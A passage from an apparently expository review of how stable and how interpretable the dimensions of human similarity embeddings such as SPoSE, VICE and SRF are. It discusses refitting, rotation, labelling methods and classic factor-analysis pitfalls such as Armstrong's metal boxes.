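| THINGS | 87% of 44 (38) | 81% of 52 (42) |
| Adjectives | 77% of 21 (16) | 72% of 22 (16) |
| Foods | 87% of 5 (4) | 63% of 16 (10) |

Muttenthaler and colleagues report that the differences in percentage were statistically significant for THINGS and foods but not for adjectives. Their test treats the 20 scores for each method as independent, but each score comes from comparing one run with the other 19, so the p-values are probably too small.

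The percentages show that a VICE dimension picked at random is more likely to return than a SPoSE one, but SPoSE had more stable dimensions in total on THINGS and on foods. VICE's pruning rule probably raises its percentage by removing many of the columns that vary most between runs. A method that kept only its single most stable column could score 100%. Some of SPoSE's extra matches may be double counts, because two columns are more likely to share a partner in a run with more columns.

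### What counts as the same dimension

A correlation of 0.8 is a loose standard for calling two axes the same. If two uncorrelated columns with equal variance are rotated by an angle $\theta$, each new column correlates with its old version at $\cos\theta$. The columns can therefore be rotated by up to about 37 degrees and still meet the 0.8 threshold.

Two dimensions can be strongly correlated and still differ in meaning. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) fitted VICE to the 4.7 million human judgements and to 20 million simulated choices from VGG-16, a network trained to classify images. The best-matched human and network dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80. One of the close pairs appeared to be about animals, but the network's dimension gave high weights to cages and mesh, and low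 weights to some images of animals. If two runs of the same model produced a pair this similar, it would nearly count as one reproduced dimension.

### Agreement without a penalty

Mahner and colleagues fitted SRF from 30 random starts on each of eight datasets. They matched dimensions on half the objects, scored them on the other half and averaged the results over 100 random splits. They then applied the Spearman–Brown formula, which turns a correlation $r$ into $2r/(1+r)$. The last column below reverses the formula to give $r$.

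| Data | Dimensions | Reported reliability | Without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities of 92 images | 2 | above 0.99 | above 0.98 |
| Similarities of 120 animal images | 10 | above 0.99 | above 0.98 |
| Similarities of 120 varied images | 6 | above 0.99 | above 0.98 |
| THINGS odd-one-out choices | 35 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| CLIP, a network trained on images and captions | 40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
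| Word associations | 268 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Recordings from macaque visual cortex | 78 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Brain scans of one person | 78 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The correction seems inappropriate here. Psychologists use it to estimate the reliability of a whole test from the correlation between its two halves, because a longer test averages out more error. Scoring two runs on half the objects makes their correlation less precise but does not lower it on average, so it does not need to be adjusted upward.

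Even without the correction, 0.92 for the THINGS choices is high. It can't be compared directly with VICE's 87%, because 0.92 is an average correlation and 87% is the share of dimensions above a threshold. SRF has no sparsity penalty to choose between tables that fit equally well, so if non-negativity left the axes free to turn a long way, runs from different starts would probably stop at different angles. The agreement between runs suggests that the 35 axes have little room to turn once SRF has fixed the similarity scale, the diagonal and the number of columns.

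This is indirect evidence about whether non-negativity fixes the axes, because an optimiser can be biased towards certain solutions and all the runs start from the same kind of random table. It is still more informative on that question than agreement between SPoSE runs, which SPoSE's penalty could produce by itself.

### Choosing a run to publish

A paper usually presents one table, so researchers must choose a run. Hebart and colleagues published the most reproducible of their 72 runs. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues also published their most reproducible run, out of 32, using odd-numbered objects to find each dimension's best match and even-numbered objects to score it. SRF uses the most central of its 30 runs. To compare accuracy, Muttenthaler and colleagues instead used the run with the median prediction error out of 20.

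Averaging the runs would remove the need to choose one, but it can produce a bad table from two good ones. If the columns of the two food tables were matched and then averaged, bread would have weights of 0.85 and 0.35, and every similarity would fall by 15%. The SRF paper rejects averaging for this reason.

Picking the most reproducible run is a sensible way to avoid an odd one, but its score is the highest of many, so it overstates how well a typical run agrees with the others. The most common solution also may not have the lowest objective. In the food example it does, because more starts reach the end of the range with the smaller sum, but this may not hold when dozens of columns can turn together.

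Averaging reproducibility over all dimensions also hides the less reproducible ones. Even the most reproducible run may contain several dimensions that most other runs lack. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues plot reproducibility for each dimension, which is more useful to a reader who wants to rely on a particular one.

### Recovering known dimensions

Nobody knows the true dimensions behind real judgements, so refitting can only show whether different runs agree. In a simulation, researchers choose the true dimensions and can check whether the method finds them.

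Mahner and colleagues gave each simulated object random non-negative weights that added up to 1, and used a parameter, $\alpha$, to control how much the dimensions overlapped. With ten dimensions and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, for example, about 14% of objects have more than nine-tenths of their weight on one dimension, compared with about one in 100 million when $\alpha$ is 1. The researchers calculated the similarities, added noise, ran SRF with the correct number of columns and matched the results to the true dimensions with the Hungarian algorithm.

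SRF recovered the dimensions accurately when overlap was low or moderate, and less well as the dimensions became more diffuse. Noise reduced recovery only modestly. When similarities were missing, SRF did better by leaving the gaps empty than by filling them with estimates first.

The uniqueness conditions predict this effect of overlap, since nearly pure objects hold the axes in place. A better optimiser would not remove it. It is hard to say how close real objects are to pure, though none in the 49-column table was strictly pure.

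Another simulation used more realistic dimensions. Each of its 1,000 repeats took 50 objects and five columns from a SPoSE table, calculated the objects' similarities and added noise. SRF detected the original columns more often than the usual method, which compares a whole similarity matrix with the one that a single column would predict. The advantage was greatest for columns that contribute little to the overall similarities, such as "fluffy/soft" or "orange". But detection is a much weaker result than recovery, because with 50 objects a correlation of about 0.24 can be statistically significant, which is too low to treat the matching column as the same dimension.

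Simulations also can't show which axes people use. The "food" and "dessert" table and the turned table give simulated choices exactly the same probabilities, so a method that reliably recovers one table must fail to recover the other.

### What agreement between runs rules out

A dimension that returns in nearly every run is not an accident of the starting point, and there is good reason to distrust dimensions that do not return. But a dimension's return does not show that people use it, because the runs all use the same judgements, penalty and objective.

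Principal component analysis, for example, gives the same axes every time, apart from ties and signs, because of its rule for choosing them. It would never return separate "metal" and "wood" columns for the wrench, the hammer and the log, however often it ran. Similarly, if SPoSE's penalty strongly favours "plain food" over "dessert", every run may find "plain food".

Refitting also repeats the errors in the data. Suppose only two people saw the tree stump with the green bottle, and both happened to pair them. Every run would use those same two answers, and all of them might merge "plant" with "green". More runs would make the merged column look more reliable without adding any evidence for it.

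A dimension can be real even if it doesn't return when the model is refitted. If only a few objects have weight on it, the optimiser may include it in some runs and merge it with a similar dimension in others. Instability is therefore only weak evidence about whether people use the dimension when they judge similarity.

### Separate judgements, people and methods

A stronger test would fit the model to two sets of judgements that share no trials. Hebart and colleagues found that many of their 66 dimensions resembled the earlier 49, but the larger dataset includes the earlier judgements, so the two sets of dimensions are not independent. Muttenthaler and colleagues came closer by using separate parts of the THINGS data in their small-sample tests, but they compared only accuracy and the number of dimensions. Matching the dimensions from one half of the data with those from the other would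 show which ones recur when the judgements change. Random starts alone would cause some disagreement, so the test would need to measure how much further agreement falls when the judgements change too.

Dividing the participants instead of the trials would be better still. A random division of trials puts answers from the same person in both halves, so that person's habits can influence both tables. The larger THINGS dataset has enough people for this, since each half would contain about 6,000 participants and 2.35 million judgements, more than the whole 2019 dataset. The halves could still share a bias, because everyone saw the same photographs. The repeat of the task used nouns instead of photographs, but its correlation with the picture task compares similarities, not axes.

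Comparing the dimensions found by different methods would show which ones depend on a particular penalty. Mahner and colleagues write in their abstract that SRF's dimensions "match those obtained by task-specific models", but they compare SRF with SPoSE on predictions and the number of dimensions, not on the dimensions themselves. SRF has 35 dimensions and SPoSE has 66, so at least 31 of SPoSE's dimensions cannot be matched one-to-one with SRF's.

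VICE and SPoSE are closer to each other. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE to obtain 68 dimensions from the 4.7 million judgements, compared with 66 from SPoSE. They matched each VICE dimension to the SPoSE dimension it correlated with most, so that they could reuse the existing labels. Every dimension has a best match, even when the correlation is low, so the matching is evidence of agreement only if the correlations are high. Because both methods require non-negative weights and favour zeros, a more demanding comparison would be with varimax, which allows negative weights and chooses its axes by a different rule.

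### Dimensions shared across vision models

The largest test of whether dimensions recur involves neural networks instead of people. Mahner, Lam and colleagues compared 162 models using 22,248 photographs of the THINGS objects (*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, 2026). For each model, they calculated the similarity between its internal responses to every pair of photographs, then factorised the similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match dimensions one-to-one between every pair of models. A dimension's *universality* is its average agreement with the dimensions matched to it in the other 161 models.

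The researchers measured agreement by the squared cosine between two columns. Unrelated non-negative columns can overlap by chance, and dense ones overlap more. For example, two unrelated columns that each give equal weight to a random half of the photographs have a cosine of about 0.5, while two that each cover a random 5% have one of about 0.05. They therefore shuffled the photographs in one table to estimate chance agreement, and adjusted the scores so that zero means chance.

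Universality ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Separate runs on the same model had a median agreement of 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached 64% of the agreement that refitting alone would allow. The standard used for SPoSE and VICE, a correlation of 0.8, corresponds to roughly 0.64 on this squared scale, so even the most widely shared dimension would on average fall short of counting as the same dimension in two models.

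The dimensions that recurred were also the easiest to interpret. Online raters looked at the top 64 photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. This gives some reason to trust interpretable dimensions more. However, removing a less universal dimension reduced the fit to a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one.

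The factorisation method alone does not explain the agreement, because random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks went through the same procedure and scored close to chance. Networks trained on narrow tasks, such as removing noise from images, also scored low. But the method tends to produce similar axes for any two models whose similarity matrices are alike. The study used the same kind of similarity measure, constraint and number of columns for all 162 models, so it is better evidence that the models share similarity structure than that they share these particular axes.

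Mahner and colleagues also tested the dimensions against human odd-one-out choices. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of the choices and the less universal half predicted 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Unlike most accuracy tests, this one depends partly on the axes, because rotating them would change which information falls into each half. It still can't identify individual dimensions, since any rotation within the more universal half would leave that half's predictions unchanged.

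## How dimensions get their labels and how far people agree

Each dimension is a column of numbers that someone has to name, no matter how often it reappears when the model is refitted. Researchers can name it themselves by looking at the objects with the highest weights, or they can ask participants to name it. They can also derive labels from lists of properties or use a language model.

### What the top objects leave out

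In the 49-dimension THINGS table, about 530 objects have some weight on a typical column, so someone who names the column from its top ten objects sees less than 2% of them.

Labelling columns by their top ten items can hide the kind of difference that the rotation problem produces, because two tables with different columns can get the same labels. Suppose both versions of the food and dessert table have dozens of foods, including at least ten desserts and at least ten other foods. In the original table, the top of one column is a mixture of foods and the top of the other is all desserts, so people would name them "food" and "dessert". In the turned table, one column contains only the foods that aren't desserts. Its top ten might include bread, apples and rice, and few people would notice that cake is missing, so they would probably write "food" again. The other column contains every food,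 but the desserts have twice the weight and fill the top ten, so people would name it "dessert".

In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, the label "mineral" may be too narrow. It names the most widely spread dimension, on which almost all of the 600 photographs have some weight, but stones and metals make up only 56 of the 200 materials. Most of the photographs with weight on "mineral" therefore probably show something else, and the dimension may represent a broader quality, such as looking hard or rough, that minerals have to an unusual degree.

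### Asking participants for names

Researchers can reduce the influence of their own expectations by asking other people to name the dimensions, as Hebart, Zheng, Pereira and Baker did in 2020 for the 49 object dimensions. In the commentary *How the mind sees the world*, Riesenhuber (2020) reports that participants labelled most of them "easily and highly consistently", with names such as "food-related" and "red".

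Twenty English speakers labelled the 36 material dimensions. They looked at photographs ordered from high to low weight on each dimension and typed words for whatever characteristic they saw, giving about two labels each per dimension.

In *A data-driven investigation of human action representations*, Dima, Hebart and Isik (2023) studied three-second videos of everyday actions. People had arranged two sets of videos on a screen by similarity, and a non-negative factorisation of these similarities gave nine or ten dimensions for each set. For each set, 51 students then saw the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring videos on every dimension and gave the dimension up to three labels.

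Almeida, Fracasso and colleagues (2023), in *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing*, started from 80 objects that people use with their hands. Participants sorted the objects' names into piles once by function, once by how people handle the objects and once by appearance. Multidimensional scaling turned the piles into 15 dimensions. Another 43 people saw ten objects from each end of a dimension, either as words (23 people) or as pictures (20 people), and gave up to five labels for the difference between the two sets of objects.

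| Items | Dimensions | Namers | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of materials | 36 | 20 | Share of responses covered by the three commonest labels | 81% on average |
| Actions, 152 videos | 9 or 10 | 51 | Share of people with a label close to the commonest one | 50% on average |
| Actions, 65 videos | 9 or 10 | 51 | Same | 34% on average |
| Hand-held objects | 15 | 43 | Share for the chosen label | About 20% for the weakest |

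For materials, the three most common labels made up an average of 81% of the labels given to each dimension. With 40.4 labels per dimension, that is about 33 labels, so each of the three would have come from about 11 of the 20 observers, provided that nobody gave the same label twice. That is good agreement for a task with so few constraints. But the paper also gives a range of 15% to 85% across dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with the average. If one dimension scored 15%, the other 35 would have to average 83% with none above 85%, so one of the three numbers is probably a misprint. A score of 15% would mean about six labels shared among the top three, or two people for each, which is very little agreement.

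All 36 material dimensions got a name, including the two whose average correlation with their best matches in 50 other runs was no higher than 0.8. A naming task always produces a most common label, so having a label isn't evidence that people found a dimension easy to name.

For the hand-held objects, Almeida and colleagues note that people agreed less on the later dimensions, such as the fifth visual one, and suggest that this is because these dimensions explain less of the variance. The most common labels for the earlier dimensions included "metal vs. other materials", "elongated vs. round" and "kitchen vs. office".

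### How scoring changes the percentage

The same responses can give very different percentages depending on how they are counted, so the table doesn't show that materials are easier to name than actions. For example, 20 people might each write one label for a column: six write "metal", five "metallic", four "silver", three "shiny" and two "tool". If only identical words count as agreement, the most common label has 30% of the responses. Merging "metal" with "metallic" raises that to 55%, and adding "silver" and "shiny" to the same group raises it to 90%. Counting the three most common labels without merging gives 75%.

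Someone has to decide which of these labels can fairly be merged. Merging "metal" with "metallic" seems safe. Adding "shiny" is more doubtful, because a glazed vase is shiny without being metal, and the people who wrote "shiny" may have seen a different pattern in the same pictures.

Dima and colleagues counted two labels as related if the distance between their word vectors was below 1.2. Word vectors are lists of numbers that are closer together for words that appear in similar contexts. This method avoids case-by-case judgement, but opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often have vectors that are close together too.

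The cut-off of 1.2 was also relative. It marked the closest tenth of all distances between labels for the same dimension, pooled over both sets of videos, so it would have been stricter if the students had agreed more closely on every dimension. The resulting percentages are useful for comparing action dimensions, but their meaning doesn't carry over to other studies.

The number of labels each person may give matters most for mixed dimensions, such as the early THINGS dimension that combined "plant-related" with "green". Suppose everyone notices both properties. If each person must choose one label, perhaps half will write "plant" and half "green", so agreement will be 50%. If each person can give two, both labels will reach 100%. The low score under the first rule could be mistaken for confusion about what the dimension represents.

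Publishing a single word for each column causes a similar loss. In the materials study, some dimensions kept several words, such as "lines, long, vertical, tubular". That label is clumsy in a figure, but it describes the column better than "long" would.

### Which objects the namers see

The number of objects shown to participants should suit the size of the group the dimension describes. The larger set of action videos had eight videos for each of 18 categories, and participants saw the top eight for each dimension. For the "driving" dimension, these were the eight driving videos. The smaller set had only three or four videos per category, so at least half of any top eight had to come from other categories.

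This may be one reason why agreement on labels was lower for the smaller set. In a separate test, participants saw seven videos with high weight on a dimension and one with low weight, and had to find the one that did not belong. They succeeded 80% of the time with the larger set and 61% with the smaller one; guessing would give 12.5%. Noisy similarity judgements are unlikely to explain the lower results, because Dima and colleagues report that the judgements were more reliable for the smaller set. The difference in label agreement, 50% for the larger set and 34% for the smaller, could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the difference in finding the low-weight video was clearly significant.

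Showing people objects with low weight helps them see what a property excludes. If the top pictures are all wrenches and saws, a wooden mallet at the low end would suggest the label "metallic", while a metal spoon there would suggest "tool". But in a sparse embedding most objects have a weight of zero, so the label may depend on which of them the researcher shows. The most informative would be zero-weight objects that resemble the top ones in most respects, though none of these studies chose them that way.

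People who see two groups also tend to describe a contrast. Some of Dima's participants labelled a dimension with a pair of opposites, such as "nature vs home", and the researchers kept only the first word. Dropping one word makes sense because, in a non-negative table, videos with zero weight on a "nature" column gain no similarity to one another from it, so "home" should not be part of its name. But keeping the first word is risky, because if a participant wrote "home vs nature" for the same column, the label would be wrongly recorded as "home".

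Multidimensional scaling, by contrast, represents similarity as closeness. Two objects at the same end of a dimension, whether "round" or "elongated", are close together on it. The two-ended labels that Almeida and colleagues used therefore suit their dimensions, but would be misleading for SPoSE's.

### Labels from lists of properties

Zheng and colleagues labelled the dimensions using lists of object properties, so nobody had to look at the pictures. Devereux and colleagues had earlier asked people to list the properties of 638 objects, which produced 5,929 properties such as "made of metal" or "is red". For the 496 objects that also appear in THINGS, Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the weights on each SPoSE dimension from these properties. Their regression allowed only non-negative coefficients and penalised their sum, so that few properties would be used. They then described each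 dimension by the properties with the largest coefficients.

Zheng and colleagues tested the predictions on objects left out of the fit and found a median correlation of 0.58 with the actual weights. They take this to mean that most dimensions can be predicted well. That seems generous, since a correlation of 0.58 corresponds to about a third of the variance, and half of the dimensions did no better.

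The remaining two-thirds may still be meaningful. The lists have gaps, and they record whether an object has a property but not how much of it. The people who wrote them also never saw the photographs on which the SPoSE weights are based.

The rule against negative coefficients also makes some columns hard to label, because they are easiest to describe by what they exclude. In the food example, the "plain food" column equals "food" minus "dessert". The regression can't subtract, so if those are the only two properties on the list, its best fit uses "food" alone, which gives a correlation of 0.41 and a label that wrongly includes cake. The other turned column equals "food" plus "dessert", so the regression can match it perfectly. A low correlation may therefore mean only that people don't have a positive way to list the property.

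With 5,929 properties and fewer than 500 objects, many different combinations of properties could predict a column about equally well. Animals tend to have legs, eyes and fur together, so the choice among these nearly coinciding properties depends on the penalty, much as the choice of axes in SPoSE depends on its own penalty. For one of the last of the 49 columns, the most influential properties included "is for birthdays", "is used in church", "is for clothes" and "does stunts". Candles would account for the first two, so a single object may have put both on the list. It would be hard to label the column from this list without looking at the pictures.

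Zheng and colleagues also did the reverse, predicting the 100 most common properties from the SPoSE weights. The median score was 0.897, which means that given one object with a property and one without it, the model ranks the one with the property higher about 90% of the time. This result is impressive, but it is not evidence for or against the labels, because the method, logistic regression with a penalty on the squared coefficients, gives the same predictions after any rotation of the table of weights. It shows that the 49 columns together contain the information that something is metal, but not that any single column does.

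### Labels from a language model

The materials researchers also obtained labels without asking people to name the dimensions, to avoid bias in the ratings. They looked for features shared by the materials with high weight on a dimension, apparently by probing a large language model, and compared the resulting labels with the participants' labels. The two sets matched closely for dimensions such as "mineral", but not for those defined purely by how the images look.

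We would expect this exception if the model worked from the names of the materials. Each material had three photographs with the same name, but people saw differences between them. They gave photographs of the same material an average similarity of 0.84, but only 0.60 for onyx, compared with 0.50 for photographs of different materials. A model that reads only the word "onyx" has no information about how the photographs differ. The researchers also found that word vectors for the material names accounted for just 11% of the variance in the similarity judgements, so labels based on names draw on a small part of the relevant information.

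A model that can process images could label dimensions directly from the photographs. It would cost much less than a panel of participants, especially for testing how a label changes when different objects are shown. But comparing its labels with people's, as the materials researchers did, again measures only agreement. If the model and the participants both work from the top of the column, both can label it "dessert" even if the column contains every food.

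### Agreement and accuracy

People agree on a label when they look at the same objects and write the same word, but the label is accurate only if it fits the weights of all the objects, including those that nobody looked at. For example, participants labelled one action dimension "eating", but it also contained videos of people preparing food, so the label was slightly too narrow.

Conversely, people may recognise a dimension but struggle to put it into words. A particular texture might make photographs look obviously alike even though English has no common word for it. The finding-the-intruder test can detect such dimensions because it doesn't require a word. For the 49 object dimensions, Hebart and his co-authors showed people example images from the high and low ends of a dimension, without a label, and asked them to rate other objects on it, as Riesenhuber describes. The ratings could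 predict how similar people would find pairs of those objects. People had evidently learned something about the dimensions from the examples, which is better evidence that the dimensions are understandable than agreement on a word would be.

Neither kind of agreement can show that the axes are the right ones. Multidimensional scaling normally does not fix the rotation of the axes, so those in the study of hand-held objects presumably came from a convention in the software. People still agreed on names for most of them and could learn to use them. Almeida and colleagues trained participants, with feedback, to sort objects from the two ends of a dimension, then tested them on new objects. Participants sorted the new objects largely by their position on the dimension. They failed to do this when the researchers shuffled the positions or ordered the objects by how common their names are.

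Those controls rule out the possibility that people can learn any arbitrary order. They don't show that people would do worse with a rotated set of axes, which would have been a harder comparison. In the example of the wrench, the hammer and the log, people naming the dimensions would probably agree on "metal" and "wood" for one table and on "metal versus wood" for the scale in the other. They could probably learn to sort new objects by either.

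The difference between labels and columns also matters when researchers compare studies by their labels. Dima and colleagues used different videos in their two experiments, so they could not correlate the weights and instead compared the average word vectors of the labels. Eating, nature, cleaning, reading and work appeared in both experiments, which is reasonable evidence that the same themes affect how people judge actions. But the two "work" columns could still have quite different boundaries, as with the columns labelled "food" and "dessert" in the two food tables. To check, the researchers would need to include some of the same videos in both experiments and compare their weights.

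## Why a convincing label can be wrong

A researcher who labels a dimension "metallic" may mean that the objects with the highest weights on it are metal, that the label predicts the weights of objects not examined when choosing it, or that people judge similarity by whether things are metal. Different observations would count against each claim.

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The label describes the top objects | Several of the top photographs show wood or plastic |
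| The label predicts other objects' weights | A metal necklace has no weight, or a wooden mallet has a lot |
| The label names a property people use | People group a silver-painted wooden spoon with metal objects as readily as they group a real metal spoon |

A label can pass one check and fail another. If the photographs with the highest weights on a dimension all show metal tools, but metal jewellery has no weight, "metallic" describes those photographs but not the whole dimension. The label can also be wrong when the weights follow metal closely, because people may be responding to a silvery shine that only metal objects have in that set of photographs.

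People who name a column see a small selection of objects, so even perfect agreement between them mainly supports the first claim. Papers often make the last claim anyway. *Core dimensions of human material perception* presents its 36 dimensions as those "along which participants appear to judge similarity", but its evidence for what they mean comes largely from words that people typed while looking at example photographs. Mahner and colleagues support the dimensions from SRF partly by noting that the top items form coherent groups, which often match distinctions known from earlier research.

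### Armstrong's metal boxes

Factor analysts ran into this problem in the 1960s, when computers made their method quick to run. In *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis*, Armstrong (1967) invented an analyst called Tom Swift, whose employer wants a short way to classify 63 metal boxes. Armstrong used random whole numbers for the sizes of the boxes and assigned seven boxes to each of nine metals. Swift gets 11 measurements of every box, but thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound determine the other six. Volume, for instance, is thickness times width times length.

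Swift runs a principal component analysis and keeps the three components that each explain more variance than a single measurement. Together they explain 90.7% of the variance. He rotates them while keeping them uncorrelated, then names each one after the measurements most strongly linked to it.

| Swift's name | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Compactness | Thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight, total edge length |
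| Intensity | Density, cost per pound |
| Shortness | Length, internal diagonal, cross-sectional area |

The fit is close, but Swift has three dimensions instead of five, and "compactness" poorly describes how the boxes were designed. If he had kept four components, he would have found thickness, length, width and "intensity", which are much closer to the actual design. Armstrong points out that Swift, who has no theory of boxes, would have no reason to prefer the four-component solution.

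When Swift adds nine more measurements, such as hardness and melting point, he gets five components and calls them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. "Intensity" now covers specific heat and molecular weight as well as density and cost. Anyone comparing the two analyses by their labels would think this component had stayed the same.

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blamed Swift's methods. For example, his rotation forced the components to be uncorrelated, although Armstrong's rules for choosing the sizes made thicker boxes tend to be wider and longer too. Preacher and MacCallum analysed a reconstruction of the data with a method that allows correlated factors, and recovered thickness, width, length and a combined factor for density and cost.

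This is a good answer to the claim that Armstrong showed factor analysis can't work, but it is less reassuring about labels. Preacher and MacCallum advise researchers to choose the number of factors partly by how interpretable the results are, which is safe only if wrong solutions are hard to interpret.

The "intensity" factor, which combines density and cost, also shows how a label can depend on the sample. Gold is the densest of the nine metals and by far the most expensive. At 1960s prices, density and cost have a correlation of about 0.8 across the nine metals, but only about 0.4 without gold. Including gold therefore makes density and cost look much more like one property, just as a shortage of brown plants can make "plant" and "green" look like one dimension.

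### Sensible names for random numbers

Swift struggled to name his components, so a careful reader might have distrusted them. Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), in *On the interpretation of factor analysis*, gave a more worrying example, in which the factors were easy to name even though they meant nothing. The data looked like 50 employees' ratings of their supervisors on 20 traits, but every rating was a random number from a published table. Armstrong and Soelberg assigned the trait names before the analysis and ran it only once, so they did not pick the best of many attempts.

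The analysis gave nine factors, which explained 71% of the variance. Four appear below, with "not" marking a trait that counted negatively.

| Name | Traits |
|---|---|
| Fascism | Not sensitive, not democratic, responsible |
| Social distance | Formal, not fair, not humble |
| Docility | Patient, shallow, not aggressive |
| Social leadership | Warm, active, enthusiastic, ambitious |

Armstrong and Soelberg found it easy to name the factors and to recall published studies that seemed to support them. Matching a dimension to a distinction from earlier research, as the SRF paper does, is therefore weak evidence for the label if nobody predicted the match.

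The 71% is less impressive than it sounds, because the nine largest of 20 components must explain at least 45% of the variance in any data. Chance explains much of the rest. With 50 raters, two unrelated traits typically have a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative, and the largest of the 190 correlations between traits will be around 0.4. Principal component analysis groups traits that happen to correlate, and a reader can usually think of a reason why they belong together.

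Armstrong and Soelberg also surveyed 46 factor-analysis papers from six journals. Thirty reported no measure of the factors' reliability, and 21 reported no measure of either reliability or validity. Research on similarity embeddings does much better, since it routinely reports accuracy on new judgements and agreement between runs. SPoSE's dimensions cannot all be noise, because noise would not predict new choices. Non-negativity also leaves less room to invent a story, because a column has no negative end where a labeller could read "democratic" as "fascism". But the experiment shows that an easily named dimension need not be real.

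### The intruder test

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) developed a way to measure a topic's coherence without asking anyone to name it. They studied topic models, which describe a collection of documents by a set of topics, each of which assigns a probability to every word. People saw a topic's five most probable words plus an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and tried to pick out the intruder. Murphy and colleagues later used the same kind of test on word embeddings.

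Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight online workers answered each question. The correlated topic model generally predicted unseen documents best but did worst on the intruder test. Chang and colleagues suggest that its intruders may sometimes have come from closely related topics, which would make them harder to spot. Still, the result is a reason not to treat predictive accuracy as evidence that people can understand a model's parts.

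The intruder test can also expose a label that leaves out a word that doesn't fit. One topic's top words were *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. Someone naming the topic would probably write "politics" and ignore *taxis*. In the test, seven of the eight workers chose *taxis*, which the model had placed in the topic, instead of the real intruder.

But the test used only five of the 8,269 words in the newspaper collection, so it cannot show where the topic's boundaries lie. It also might not have exposed the random factors. Someone who saw *warm*, *active*, *enthusiastic*, *ambitious* and *shallow* might well pick *shallow* and so confirm the label "social leadership".

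Results also depend on the choice of intruder. In the turned version of the food and dessert table, one column contains bread and apples but no cake. If the intruder is a hammer, everyone will spot it, and the column will pass as "food". Cake also has zero weight on this column, so it is an equally valid intruder. It is a much better test because many people would probably miss it among the other foods, which would show that "food" is the wrong label.

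Chang and colleagues' other test comes closer to checking what lies beyond the top words. People saw a document's title and opening sentences with four topics, three of which the model had assigned to the document, and tried to pick the one that did not belong. Researchers could test an embedding the same way by showing people an object with example photographs from four columns, only three of which give the object a high weight. If the objects came from the middle of each column as well as the top, the test would show whether the weights make sense to people beyond the highest-weighted objects.

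### How a surplus column can look meaningful

Mahner and colleagues warn that if SRF has more columns than it needs, the extra ones can fit noise, and that such columns "may appear semantically coherent". There are at least two ways a column fitted to noise can end up grouping objects that belong together.

One reason a convincing label can be wrong is that objects are related in many ways. Suppose someone labelling a dimension can think of 500 properties, each true of a tenth of all objects and independent of the others. If we pick ten objects at random, there is a 56% chance that at least one property fits five or more of them. Someone who expects to find a pattern may use that property as the label and treat the objects it doesn't fit as exceptions.

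In the comparison of vision models, however, raters found no clear meaning in most of the least universal dimensions. If surplus columns contained random objects, people would probably find no clear meaning in many of them either.

A surplus column that splits a real dimension is harder to detect. A model can split a "food" column into two proportional copies without changing any similarity. When the judgements are noisy, it can fit them slightly better by giving different objects more weight in each copy, and which objects those are depends on the noise. Both columns still contain only food, so both look coherent.

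When noise splits a group of objects between two columns, the columns may seem to have different meanings. Suppose 30 animals, ten of them farm animals, are split evenly at random. In about a quarter of such splits, at least seven of the ten farm animals land in the same column, which someone might then label "farm animals". If there are five groups of this size, such as large animals or striped ones, and each splits independently, the chance that at least one divides this unevenly is about 75%. The person labelling the column would be right about the animals in it but wrong to conclude that people treat farm animals as a separate kind.

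Refitting a model to the same data reuses the same noise, so it may not reveal that a dimension arose by chance. Armstrong and Soelberg recommended running the whole analysis on random data for comparison. For an embedding, a more informative test would be to simulate choices from a table with, say, 35 known columns, fit a model with 66 columns and ask people to name all 66. If people named the surplus columns as readily as the real ones, a sensible name would be no reason to keep a column.

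### One label, two different columns

Even when a column reflects stable structure, its label can hide what else it contains. The clearest evidence comes from comparing people with VGG-16, an image-classifying network. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues obtained 68 dimensions from human choices and 70 from the network's simulated choices. Two experts, who did not know each dimension's source, rated each one as mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly semantic (such as "food-related"), a mixture of both, or unclear.

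A clear majority of the human dimensions were semantic, and only a few were mixed. The network had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. The experts found only five human dimensions and six network dimensions unclear, so nearly all the dimensions from both sources seemed to have a meaning. The experts gave the same answer about 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest.

Some of the network's dimensions seemed to match human ones, including an "animal" dimension and a "string" dimension. The researchers then looked for images with high weight on one dimension of a matched pair and low weight on the other. The human "animal" dimension contained only animals, while the network's also included cages and mesh. The network's "string" dimension included things that were not string-like, perhaps because it responded to anything thin and curvy.

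This finding is especially useful because the network's labels had already passed three other tests. For these, the researchers used a regression to predict each dimension's weight for any new image from the network's internal activity. First, heat maps of the image regions that influenced a dimension generally fitted its label. Second, images generated to score as high as possible on a dimension also generally fitted its label. Third, when the researchers edited the colour, shape or background of an image, the weights mostly changed as expected from the labels.

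All three results could occur even if cages also have weight in the "animal" column. An image generated to maximise a dimension shows what produces the highest scores, as the top-scoring images do. The procedure also rewarded images that scored high on the chosen dimension relative to the others, so it favoured pure examples over borderline ones. Editing can show that a named property affects a dimension, but it can't rule out other properties. The researchers found the misfits only when they searched for images where the label and the weight disagreed.

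Similar choices do not guarantee similar reasons either. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues deleted the dimensions one at a time for 10 million triplets to find which one most influenced each choice. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, the person and the network made the same choice for apparently different reasons. These reasons depend on the axes, as the wrench and hammer example showed, but the result is still a good reason not to infer the property people used from the choice they made.

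### Tests that could refute a label

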